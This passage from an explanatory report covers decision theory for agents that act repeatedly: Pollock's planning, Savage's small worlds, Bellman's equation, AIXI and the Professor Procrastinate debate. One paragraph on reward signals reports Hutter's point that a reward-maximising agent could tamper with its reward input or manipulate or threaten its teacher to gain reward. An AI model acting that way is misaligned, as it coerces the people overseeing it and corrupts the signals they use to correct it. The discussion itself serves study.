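Each plan competes with the one below it, because carrying out both would send copies to both offices, and each is worth less than the one below. As long as the robot can think of further useful errands, every plan has a better competitor, so under the rule the robot cannot adopt any of them. Pollock calls this result absurd and concludes that "better plan" cannot mean "plan with a higher expected value".

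The comparison looks unfair because the errand has nothing to do with the document. Pollock considers the objection that unrelated plans should not be combined to form a rival plan. He answers that carrying gold and carrying silver are also unrelated aims, so a ban on combining unrelated plans would exclude the two-trip plan that he wanted decision theory to recommend.

That refutes a ban on merging, but not the milder requirement that both sides of a comparison include the same errands. Office 1 beats office 2 by 1 whether both include no errands, one or two. The order reverses only when we compare a longer plan with a shorter one. The example shows that we can compare the expected values of plans only when the plans have the same scope, but it is difficult to say what the right scope is.

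### Policies that cover everything

Complete policies all cover the same decision points. In the three-step problem, each of the 128 policies prescribes an action at all seven, so there is nowhere to add another action. If recharging is possible at step 3, some of the 128 policies already include it.

Pollock considers the same idea for *universal plans*, which prescribe what an agent will do for the rest of its existence. He grants that nobody can extend such plans, that any two of them compete strongly, and that it seems quite plausible to compare them by expected value. But he objects that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, about 10⁹⁰, and he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ for the number of elementary particles in the universe. So his logical objection to ranking plans applies to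 partial plans, and only the practical objection applies to universal plans.

The practical objection can apply even to a problem that people find trivial. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock imagines a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. The player has 300 turns to push buttons and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks remain.

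The best plan is to push every button once and never look. A first push succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth 55 − 2 = $53. A block that doesn't move after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again is worth only 10 − 2 = $8. The player has just enough turns to push each button once. Pollock reports that everyone he asked found this plan immediately.

A planner that works through the possible states has a much harder task. Each block may be on or off the table and greasy or clean, which gives 2⁶⁰⁰ states. Because the grease is invisible, a policy must also cover the player's possible states of belief, and Pollock puts the number of reachable ones at more than 10⁷⁴⁴. The buttons can also be pushed in about 10⁶¹⁴ different orders, all equally good. A planner that lists sequences has a separate plan for each order, while one that leaves the order open has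 a single plan. Pollock suggests that people manage partly because they consider only the situations that their chosen plan could lead to.

Dividing the problem into small pieces and finding a complete policy for each would reduce the number of policies to consider, but the resulting policies may not combine well. With a single block and plenty of turns, it makes sense to push again if the block is still there. With 300 blocks and 300 turns, every repeated push uses a turn that would have been worth $53 on a fresh block. Pollock argues more generally that solving small problems exactly does not avoid his argument, because the best policy for a larger problem need not contain the best policy for a part of it.

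He grants that exact methods suit narrow tasks. He says a mail-delivery robot might well work by ranking plans if its designers limited the plans it could consider. His argument is about agents like a planetary rover, which discovers on the way that sand of a certain colour is too loose to drive on, or sees a sandstorm coming and acquires the goal of finding shelter. Savage's single decision would have to cover both possibilities before the rover landed.

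### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative starts from the plans an agent already has. He presented it in *Locally Global Planning* (2000) and at greatest length in the book *Thinking about Acting* (2006). Agents make *local plans*, which are small and have limited aims. Their *master plan* combines all the local plans they have adopted but not yet carried out. A master plan is much smaller than a universal plan. Thirty local plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 prescriptions, and it prescribes nothing for situations that none of the thirty covers.

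The agent judges a proposed change by what it does to the master plan. If M is the master plan, C is a change and MΔC is the master plan after the change, then the *marginal expected value* of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

where EV is expected value. Pollock's principle is that making a change is rational if and only if this difference is positive. The agent begins with an empty master plan, considers a change, makes it if it is an improvement, and goes on to consider another. The procedure has no last step.

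Here is how the office robot might proceed if it happened to think of office 2 first.

| Change considered | Master plan before | Master plan after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the copy for office 2 | 0 | 7 | Make the change |
| Add recharging | 7 | 11 | Make the change |
| Add the copy for office 1 | 11 | 9 | Reject it |
| Replace office 2 with office 1 | 11 | 12 | Make the change |

Recharging no longer favors one office over the other. The robot adds recharging to the master plan on its own merits and keeps it there when the destination changes. The robot can therefore compare the offices like for like, which was missing from the errand example, without planning the rest of its existence.

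The last two rows show why Pollock defines the value of a *change*, not just of an added plan. In his example, a robot truck intends to buy fuel at one station and learns of a cheaper one. Adding the second stop would send it to both, so it has to delete the first. Some changes must also add several plans at once. If the truck with the gold and silver has adopted the single overloaded trip, worth 16, replacing that with either the gold trip or the silver trip alone lowers the value to 9. Only deleting the overloaded trip and adding both of the others raises the value, to 18, and a planner that considered one replacement at a time would never find that change.

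An agent can use the principle to decide whether to make a change it has thought of, but not to decide which changes to think of. Pollock says a full theory must cover both, and he offers a tentative sketch that rests on four assumptions. The first is that plans an agent makes by working back from a valuable goal will normally have positive value. The second is that the value of two merged plans will ordinarily be the sum of their separate values. The third is that feasible reasoning will reveal the exceptions, and the fourth is that small repairs, such as reordering steps, will often deal with them.

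The second assumption lets the agent add a plan worth 4 and expect the total to rise by 4 without recalculating everything else. Pollock treats it as a default that the agent drops as soon as it has a reason to. He argues that we generally expect unrelated events not to affect one another, and that decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible if values changed too often with context. The agent then searches its master plan for anything that would make the sum wrong, as the errands across town did with the delivery.

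The sketch also covers preparation for goals the agent does not have yet. Someone walking through tiger country carries a gun, although escaping from a tiger becomes a goal only if a tiger appears. Pollock advises valuing the goal as if it were real, multiplying by the probability that it will become real, and then assessing the plan as usual. Carrying the gun pays off only if the person later uses it, and whether they need to use it also depends on chance.

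Pollock distinguishes this approach from Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which an agent sets a threshold and accepts any plan that reaches it. A satisficer keeps its plan even after learning of a better one, whereas Pollock's agent switches. But switching helps only if the agent discovers the better plan in time. Once a truck's springs have broken, learning that two trips would have been better does little to help its owner.

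The master plan does not remove the need for self-prediction either. Pollock includes the probability that the agent will be *able* to attempt each later step, given the steps before it, but not a separate probability that it will be able to attempt the step and do something else. For an agent like the one that has the key but wanders off, his calculation would give a master plan too high a value.

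In a review of *Thinking about Acting*, Adam Morton doubts that Pollock's procedure requires as little thought as it seems to. A traveller who used it to choose a paperback at an airport would have to see each book as part of a structured plan, and compare those plans within an outline of a large part of their life. Morton writes that "the finite is more complex than the infinite", in the sense that taking one's limits into account can require more thought than ignoring them. He admits that this criticism is partly unfair, because Pollock argues at each stage that the burden is manageable and does not ask the agent to optimise its outline of life.

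Morton's main objection is that Pollock never justifies this division of effort. Pollock's agent calculates the details carefully but examines the overall direction much less. Another agent might divide its effort differently and do better, and a procedure made of efficient parts may not be efficient as a whole. People also make mistakes, and Morton suspects that routines that save calculation tend to be harder to follow correctly. A procedure that would serve an agent well if followed may therefore not be one the agent should *try* to follow. This objection applies equally to choosing a complete policy.

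### Small worlds

Savage had seen the problem of scale half a century earlier. He wrote that looking before one leaps, taken to its extreme, means choosing one policy here and now for every detail of the rest of one's life. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to doing it, even for a picnic or a game of chess. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians nevertheless treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

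Savage wanted to keep the principle but apply it only to *small worlds*, simplified problems that leave out most distinctions. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. In such a world the options are limited and equal in scope, which excludes Pollock's errands. Someone still has to decide what a small world includes, and Savage doubted that anyone could state complete and precise principles for doing so. He thought it was a matter of judgement and experience.

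The choice of boundary can change which delivery is better. Suppose that the recharging station is next door to office 2, so that recharging is worth 6 after a delivery there and still 4 after a delivery to office 1. If the small world contains only the two deliveries, office 1 is better, by 8 to 7. If it also includes recharging, office 2 is better, by 13 to 12. Leaving recharging out was harmless only while it added the same amount to both options. Savage's small worlds and Pollock's local plans thus depend on much the same assumption, but Pollock's agent is supposed to keep looking for cases where it fails.

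Savage also showed that a person's preferences in a small world can be consistent and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. How much the convertible is worth to him depends partly on whether he will get a long vacation somewhere warm. He thinks the vacation has a probability of 0.5, and the convertible would be worth 3 more than the sedan with the vacation and 1 more without it. If we offered him bets on the vacation with the two cars as prizes, and treated each car's value as fixed, we would infer that he gives the vacation a probability of (0.5 × 3)/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. His bets could nevertheless satisfy all of Savage's conditions for rational preference. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* only if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the whole world.

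A small world's consequences can also contain later choices. Savage observes that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. He thinks one can ignore this, "at least in a first attack", by letting the best available act stand for the whole set. The key to the box is also such an opportunity. On Savage's shortcut, holding the key is worth 10, which is right only for an agent that will open the box.

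## How do step-by-step formulas value the first action?

Savage valued a cash prize by the best thing it could buy. An agent can likewise value any situation by the best thing it could do from there, and the step-by-step formulas apply this method at every decision point.

There are two ways to extend expected utility to an agent that acts more than once. The agent can choose a complete policy at the start and then follow it, as Savage proposed. Or it can apply expected utility at each decision point and choose only the action for that moment. The result of that action still depends on what the agent does later, but the agent knows that it will use expected utility then too. So it can predict what it would choose in each situation it might reach, and count the consequences when choosing its first action. In the ten-step problem with the coloured lights, the first method requires one choice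 among 2¹⁰²³ policies, and the second requires ten choices between two actions. Both methods lead to the same behaviour under conditions that many problems meet.

### Working backwards

*Backward induction* starts with the last choice. At step 2 of the key-and-box example, an agent with the key gets 10 for opening the box and nothing for the other four moves, so holding the key is worth 10. An agent without the key gets nothing whatever it does, so not having the key is worth 0. At step 1, the agent adds these values to what it gets immediately. The coin is worth 2 + 0 = 2 and the key is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so it buys the key.

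The mathematician Richard Bellman put this procedure into a general equation in the 1950s. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and let V(h) be the most it can expect to gain from that point on. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e|h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here *e* is what the agent observes after action *a*, and r(e) is the accompanying reward, such as −1 for paying for the key. The last term is the value of the new history, which is the old one with *a* and *e* added. After the final step, V is 0. The equation defines each value in terms of later ones, so the agent can compute them backward from the final step. It expresses what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be the best ones for the situation it led to.

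The earlier expansion weighted each second action by P(a₂|a₁), the agent's self-prediction. Bellman's equation instead takes the maximum over second actions. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so Bellman's equation never gives a lower value than self-prediction does. The two values are equal only if the agent is certain to choose one of the best second actions. In the key example, 10q − 1 equals 9 only when q is 1.

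In the ten-step problem, backward induction needs only two values at each of the 1,023 decision points, 2,046 in all. But the work grows with the number of situations. In Pollock's puzzle of the 300 greasy blocks, even if a planner grouped situations that differ only in irrelevant ways, Pollock calculates that it would have 2³⁰⁰ groups, one for each set of buttons, and that the standard algorithms would have to work back through every order of pushing them.

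The agent also has to look far enough ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) considers a chess-playing agent that is rewarded only when it wins a game. If it maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, even if it also received small rewards for the pieces on the board.

### A key that may break

Suppose that the key has a 20% chance of breaking on the way to the box, and that the agent sees whether it has broken before choosing its move at step 2. A sound key is then worth 10 and a broken one 0, so buying the key is worth

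−1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.

This is still more than the coin. The coin would become the better choice only if the chance of breaking exceeded 70%.

The frosty lock also failed one time in five, but that agent remembered to try the lid only nine times in ten, which lowered the key's value to 6.2. Bellman's equation would give 7 for that key as well, because it averages over the chance that the lock fails but assumes the agent always makes its best move, which here is to try the lid.

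So far the agent gains nothing by seeing the key break, because it has nothing better to do when the key is broken. Now suppose reading the newspaper is worth 3, with or without a key. The agent's best expected total then depends on when it learns whether the key broke.

| When the agent learns whether the key breaks | Best behaviour | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Only after choosing both actions | Buy the key and try the lid | −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7 |
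| Between step 1 and step 2 | Buy the key, then open the box if it is sound and read if it is broken | −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.6 |
| Before step 1 | Buy only a key that will hold; otherwise take the coin and read | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 |

The three totals come from the same payoffs and probabilities and differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. We get 7 by averaging over whether the key breaks for each pair of actions, then picking the pair with the highest average. We get 8.2 by picking the best pair for a sound key and the best pair for a broken one, then averaging, as though the agent could choose its first action already knowing whether the key breaks. Bellman's equation gives 7.6 because it nests its maxima and averages in the order in which the agent acts and learns.

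### AIXI in one line

Bellman's equation requires the probabilities P(e|h, a). AIXI, the ideal learner from which Self-AIXI descends, does not start with a known world. It considers every computable one. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out the whole agent in a single line:

```
a_k  =  argmax_{a_k}  Σ_{o_k r_k}  ...  max_{a_m}  Σ_{o_m r_m}
            [ r_k + ... + r_m ]  ×  Σ_{w : T(w, a_1..a_m) = o_1 r_1 .. o_m r_m}  2^(−ℓ(w))
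```

This report writes w and T for Hutter's q and U, which already have other meanings here. The agent is in cycle k, and its last cycle is m. In each cycle it performs an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | A computer program that could be running the agent's world |
| 2^(−ℓ(w)) | The weight of that program, where ℓ(w) is its length in bits; each extra bit halves the weight |
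| T(w, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | A condition that keeps only the programs that, given these actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards; T is a universal computer that runs them |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now until the end |
| Σ over oₖrₖ, …, oₘrₘ | An average over everything the world might send back |
| max over the later actions, up to aₘ | The best action at each later step, given what has happened by then |
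| arg max over aₖ | The action with the highest total, which the agent now performs |

Suppose only two programs fit what the agent has seen so far, a 3-bit program in which keys hold and a 5-bit program in which they break. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the agent acts as if the key had a 20% chance of breaking, and the formula values buying it at 7, as before. (The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply the value of every action by the same number.) If the key then holds, the 5-bit program no longer fits the history. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

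The formula alternates between maxima and sums for the reason the broken key example showed. Hutter compares this to minimax, in which a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's. AIXI replaces the opponent's best move with an average over the world's possible responses, so the procedure is called *expectimax*.

The same nesting makes AIXI explore when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose it gives a lock a 20% chance of always working and an 80% chance of being rusted shut for good. On a single day, the key is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, less than the coin's 2. Over two days, an agent that tries the lock on the first day gets 18 if it works, because it buys a key again on the second. If the lock is rusted, the agent loses 1 and then takes a coin, totaling 1. The average is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.4, compared with 4 for two coins. Trying the lock comes out ahead because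 the formula takes the second day's maximum after the first day's observation, so the calculation includes what the agent will do with the information. The formula has no separate term that rewards curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts this with learning algorithms that add a bonus for novelty, since AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its surroundings.

No computer can run the formula exactly, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell what they will all do. Hutter designed a limited version that performs at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most time t per cycle. This version takes about t × 2ˡ time per cycle, which is far too long to be practical even when l is only 100.

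### Where the self-prediction went

AIXI's formula maximizes over every action from cycle k onwards and has no factor like P(a₂|a₁). Its programs take actions as inputs and determine what the world would send back after any sequence of them, but they contain no information about which sequence the agent is likely to perform. The agent doesn't need to predict its later actions because the formula treats them as choices, just like its present action.

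This only makes sense in the usual model in AI, where the agent is outside its environment. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption *dualism*. It also rules out an environment that contains information about the agent beyond its actions. Hutter asks whether AIXI has a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, but leaves the question open.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) contrasts AIXI with Self-AIXI, which, unlike AIXI, predicts its own behaviour. If both agents know how the lock works but Self-AIXI has opened the box four times in ten in the past, AIXI values the key at 9 and Self-AIXI at 3.

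AIXI's figure of 9 for the key still depends on what happens at step 2. The figure is correct for an agent that will carry out the same maximisation again when it reaches the box. Any other agent may not use the key, so 9 is only what the key would be worth if it did.

### Rewards along the way, or one utility for the whole history

AIXI and Bellman's equation add up rewards that arrive step by step. The one-step formula gives a single utility to each outcome, and an outcome can be an entire history. We can apply backward induction to such utilities too. Instead of starting with 0 after the last step, we start with U(h), the utility of the complete history, and then alternate the maxima and averages without adding any rewards:

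V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e|h, a) × V(h, a, e)

In a special case, utility is a sum of rewards, U(h) = r₁ + … + rₘ. The agent can then ignore rewards it has already received when choosing what to do next, because they add the same amount to every continuation. The price of the key therefore matters at step 1 but not at step 2.

With a utility for whole histories, the best choice can depend on the past. Suppose that at step 2 the agent must choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it maximises its expected total, it takes the gamble, which is worth 5, whatever it did at step 1. But suppose it only cares about reaching 5, so that a history has utility 1 if its total is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. If it took the coin, it has 2, so the certain 4 is enough and it should refuse the gamble. If it paid for the key, it has −1, so the certain 4 would leave it with only 3 and it should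 gamble. Backward induction handles both cases as long as it treats the two histories as different decision points.

Hutter's version of Bellman's equation uses complete histories as states. Textbooks usually use states such as a position on a chessboard, which many different histories can lead to. With complete histories, no state occurs more than once in the agent's life, and the equation needs no assumption that the present position contains everything relevant about the past. The disadvantage is that the agent can never reuse a value it worked out for one history when it meets a similar situation later.

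We can also translate a utility for whole histories into rewards by giving no reward until the last step, then giving the full utility as the reward. Hutter's chess rewards have this form, since the reward for a win depends on the whole game and arrives only at the end. The translation fails if the reward can depend only on the latest observation and that observation does not record what came before. In the debt example, the final observation "received 4" would need a reward of 1 after the coin and 0 after the key.

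AIXI also differs in receiving its rewards through its input, like everything else it observes. An agent that maximises such a signal might gain by interfering with the signal or with whoever sends it. Hutter thinks AIXI probably would not tamper with its own reward system, because doing so would make it die early and lose later reward, but he lists manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way it could get more reward. If utility instead depended on what actually happens, a false signal would not increase it, though the agent would still have to infer what had happened from its observations.

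### When the two methods agree

Choosing step by step leads to the same behaviour as choosing a policy once if four conditions hold. The agent must keep the same utility function over time, update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and forget nothing. The world must respond to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them.

Two steps are enough to see why. Let a₁ be the first action and e what the agent observes afterwards. A policy consists of a₁ and a rule f that names a second action f(e) for each possible observation. Let Q(a₁, e, a₂) be the expected utility of the second action once the agent has done a₁ and seen e:

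Q(a₁, e, a₂) = Σₒ P(o|a₁, e, a₂) × U(o)

The expected utility of the whole policy is then

EU(a₁, f) = Σₑ P(e|a₁) × Q(a₁, e, f(e)).

Suppose we hold a₁ fixed and look for the best rule. Each observation contributes one term to the sum, and the only part of the rule in that term is the action for that observation. Changing what the agent would do after seeing a broken key has no effect on the term for a sound one. So we can make the sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible by itself:

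max over f of EU(a₁, f) = Σₑ P(e|a₁) × maxₐ₂ Q(a₁, e, a₂)

The left side is the value of the best policy that begins with a₁, and the right side is the value that backward induction gives to a₁, so both methods rank the first actions identically. When the agent chooses again at step 2, it maximises Q(a₁, e, a₂). The best rule's action for that observation already does this, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. For longer problems, we can apply the same argument to the last two steps, then to the last three, and so on. Hutter states a general theorem that, for AIXI-like agents in a known environment, choosing the best policy and choosing by the nested formula produce the same actions.

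In the example with the breakable key and the newspaper, a rule assigns one of five moves to a sound key and one of five to a broken key, so there are 25 rules. An agent that compares all 25 finds that the best one, with a total of 7.6, is to open the box if the key is sound and read the newspaper if it is broken. Backward induction finds the same rule by evaluating only ten moves, five for each condition of the key.

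The proof uses all four conditions. It assumes that the later self maximises the same Q that the agent calculates at the start. The later self would maximise something else if it had a different utility function, had changed its probabilities other than by conditioning on a₁ and e, or could not remember a₁ and e. AIXI meets the memory condition by storing its whole history.

The formula accounts for the condition about the world through P(e|a₁), which does not contain the agent's rule f. If someone had predicted the rule and broken the key in advance whenever the rule was a bad one, the probability of a sound key would depend on f, and we could no longer choose the actions separately. Everitt and colleagues prove that this dependence cannot arise in their causal theory, where future actions do not count as evidence. The probability of the next observation is therefore the same whether the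 agent supposes only its next action or its whole future policy. In evidential decision theory these probabilities can differ, because a policy may be evidence about the agent's hidden state.

The first condition also requires all the selves to count rewards up to the same date. Suppose the game has a third step, but the agent always counts only the current step and the next. A chest worth 20 is available at step 3, and the agent must use step 2 to walk there. At step 1 the agent counts only the coin, the key and the box, so it buys the key and plans to open the box. At step 2 it also counts the chest, so it leaves the box and walks to the chest. It ends with −1 + 20 = 19. An agent that counted all three steps from the start would take the coin, walk to the chest and end with 22.

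Everitt and colleagues call this kind of *time inconsistency* an artifact of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. By taking the maximum at step 1, the agent predicted that it would open the box. The prediction was wrong because the agent added up a different set of rewards at the later step. This problem does not arise when the agent has a fixed lifetime, such as AIXI's m, though other difficulties can arise when there is no end date.

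Backward induction and choosing a whole policy at once are guaranteed to agree only on what the agent actually does. The best policy can prescribe anything at a decision point the agent never reaches. If the box held only 1, the agent should take the coin, and "take the coin, but nap if you ever hold the key" would have the same expected utility as "take the coin, but open the box if you ever hold the key". An agent that chooses a policy once could choose either. Backward induction always produces a policy that would open the box, because it determines the best move with the key before determining whether to buy one.

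### Improving a policy one action at a time

An agent that already has a policy might try to improve it by changing only one action. For example, the agent might start with the policy "buy no key, open no box" in the original game, where the key never breaks and the newspaper is worth nothing. Under this policy, the agent takes the coin at step 1 and would nap at step 2 if it ever held the key.

| At step 1 | At step 2 with the key | Total from the start |
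|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | Nap | 2 |
| Take the coin | Open the box | 2 |
| Buy the key | Nap | −1 |
| Buy the key | Open the box | 9 |

If the agent changes only the first action, it buys a key and then takes a nap, and its total falls from 2 to −1. If it changes only the second, its total stays at 2 because it doesn't have the key. An agent that considers these changes one at a time, judging each by the total counted from the start, therefore stays at 2, even though changing both actions would give it 9. It could accept changes that make no difference and reach "open the box" by chance, but it would have no reason to prefer that to watering the plant.

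The agent can get out of this trap by changing one action at a time if it judges the second action as though it had already bought the key. Opening the box is then worth 10 and napping is worth 0, so it switches from napping to opening the box. Its total is still 2, because its policy is now to take the coin but open the box if it ever holds the key. Buying the key would now raise the total to 9, so the agent changes the first action as well.

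The *one-shot deviation principle* generalises this. It states that a policy is optimal, from the start and from every other point the agent might reach, if changing its action at any single decision point, and keeping everything else the same, would never leave the agent better off from that point onwards. The test has to include points that the current policy avoids, because otherwise "buy no key, open no box" would pass.

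For a problem with a last step, the proof again uses backward induction. If no single change helps at the last step, every last action is the best one for its situation. Each action one step earlier is then followed by the best possible actions, so if changing it alone doesn't help, it is also the best one for its situation. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first action.

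*Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) proves a version of the principle for a problem without a last step. A radio user repeatedly chooses which channels to sense, following the *myopic* policy of maximising the immediate reward. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a constant factor, so if another policy were better, its advantage would show up within a finite number of steps. The proof uses this to find a single change that would already improve on the myopic policy. Looking one step ahead is therefore sometimes enough, and the principle can be used to check whether it is.

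Game theorists use the same test for several players. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) divides a game into pieces and checks whether any player could gain by changing their strategy within one piece, assuming play reaches that piece. If no player could, the strategies form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' in every part of the game that can stand alone, including parts the players never reach.

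To apply the test, the agent needs to know what would happen at decision points it intends to avoid. A world-model like AIXI's can predict this because it takes any sequence of actions as input. The agent also needs a policy that specifies an action at those points, which a partial plan may not do. The truck owner who had adopted the single overloaded trip, worth 16, could not improve on it by substituting the gold trip or the silver trip alone. A policy would also have specified what to do after taking the gold but not the silver. At that point, going back for the silver is worth 9 and stopping is worth nothing, so the owner would change a policy of stopping to one of going back. Taking the gold first is then worth 18, so a second change to a single action replaces the overloaded trip with the gold trip.

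## Should the agent assume its best later choice or predict its actual one?

Bellman's equation values the key at 9 because it assumes that the agent will make its best move at step 2. Many agents could take the good second action, and know they could, but probably won't. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have asked whether such an agent should choose its first action based on the best thing it could do next or on what it will probably do.

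### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example in moral philosophy is Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the original version, from 1978, in which Holly Smith imagined a student asking a professor for comments on a paper before a job talk. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter changed the comments to a book review in 1986. In their version, which Chung (2019) retells in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor is the best person to review the book, and it would be best if she said yes and wrote the review. But if she said yes, she would keep putting it off, and nobody would review the book.

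The philosophers give no figures, so let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0. If she accepts, she has a 0.1 chance of writing, so accepting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, compared with 6 for declining. Accepting would be the better choice only if her chance of writing were above 0.6.

According to *actualism*, she should decline, because an agent ought to perform an act if what would actually happen after it, including what the agent would go on to do, is better than what would happen after any alternative. According to *possibilism*, she should accept, because an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform over the rest of her life. Actualists therefore predict the agent's later actions and use that prediction in the calculation, while possibilists take the maximum over later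 actions, as Bellman did.

Both sides usually agree that Procrastinate *can* write the review. She can say yes today, and once she has, she can write it. They disagree about whether this ability makes the finished review relevant to what she should do today.

Actualists can point out that the book gets a decent review from someone else if Procrastinate follows their advice, and will probably get none if she follows the possibilists' advice. Christopher Woodard adds a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, which would be best for her. But she is afraid of flying and would not board, so buying the ticket would waste her money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the waste is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, and he sees no reason to treat moral choices differently.

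Possibilists reply that the choice should depend on what the agent can control. Only Procrastinate herself would keep her from writing, yet on the actualist view her bad habits excuse her from work that a better colleague would have to do. On that view, a professor with a 0.9 chance of writing ought to accept, since accepting has an expected utility of 9 and declining has 6, but if she lets her habits worsen until the chance is 0.1, she no longer has to accept.

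In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but he wouldn't, so actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst possible result. If Procrastinate accepts because accepting belongs to the best series, she will probably end up with 0. Making that result much worse would not change the possibilist verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on what she would do. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write. This lets them go on blaming her for the missing review. But it also concedes much of the practical question, since a professor who expects not to write will get useful guidance on how to answer the invitation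 only from the conditional obligation.

Advice raises a similar difficulty. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that the friend should say this but denies that the advice would be true. He compares the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. This may explain how a friend could be right to give false advice, but it is less help to an agent choosing for itself, because the agent has to believe the advice in order to follow it.

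Possibilism can also excuse people's vices. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity, and he could donate his spare income tomorrow in either case. Playing games and then donating would be as good as reading and then donating, so possibilism permits him to play games, even though he would donate only if he read Singer.

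### Two lists of options

Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep part of each view. They held the actualist view that an option's value depends on what the agent would do if it took the option. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they added that choosing which options to compare is a separate matter, which depends on exactly which question one wants to answer. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are "accept" and "decline", but she ought to accept and write if they are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline".

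She can't do both, which looks like a refutation. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage from *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she can still do everything she ought to do. She ought to say no only because she would not write after saying yes. If she did say yes and write, she would no longer be obliged to say no.

Jackson and Pargetter must reject the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. On their view, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but it is not the case that she ought to accept. It is also unclear on their view which list she should use when deciding how to answer the invitation. The one-step formula has the same ambiguity. It gives 1 for "accept" and 10 for "accept and write", and both figures are correct for the option described, but the second doesn't help her if she can't choose that option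 today.

### What she can secure today

Smith's later view, and the *securitist* views that developed from it, start from what the agent can bring about by deciding now. Suppose two professors would each fail to write the review if they accepted. The first would put it off whatever she decided today. The second would fail only because she would accept without meaning to write it. If she sincerely decided today to accept and write, she would do both.

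Simple actualism implies that both should decline. Securitists agree about the first professor, because no decision open to her today would get the review written. But they think the second professor should accept and write. If a sincere decision gave her a 0.8 chance of writing, "accept, meaning to write" would be worth 8, compared with 6 for declining. Predicting that she would make a false promise doesn't excuse her for declining, because she is free not to make one.

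Smith used a driving example to show why an agent should not hold its present choices fixed. Jones is behind a slow truck in a tunnel where changing lanes is illegal. She is about to change lanes without accelerating, which would disrupt traffic. If we hold fixed that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If we hold fixed that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, to disrupt traffic less. If she followed both recommendations, she would stay in her lane, accelerate and hit the truck. The mistake is to treat a choice as a fact while she is still making it. Smith therefore compares packages of everything the agent does at one time, and the best package here is to stay in the lane and not accelerate.

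Douglas Portmore restricts the attitudes that an agent may rely on. Suppose that in the afternoon someone can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner instead of pizza, but only by forming the irrational belief that his life depends on it. Portmore denies that this person is obliged to eat the healthy dinner, because he isn't obliged to form the belief. In a separate argument for what he calls rationalist possibilism, Portmore argues that we should not simply treat an agent's future beliefs, desires and intentions as fixed, because he thinks agents have as much of the relevant kind of control over these as over their voluntary acts.

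Critics object that securitism still excuses the first professor, whose vices are merely harder to overcome. Jacob Ross raises a different problem with the case of Sally, a good person whose character kidnappers will corrupt within five years. The best she can ensure now is that she will then kill one person instead of two, but when the time comes she will be able to kill no one. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she ought to kill no one. Ross's alternative requires her at every moment to do the best she can at that moment, holding fixed only what is not up to her then. An agent that chooses step by step can follow this rule without contradiction if it uses its forecast of the second action when choosing the first, but doesn't treat that forecast as an instruction when the second choice arrives.

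### When the stakes decide

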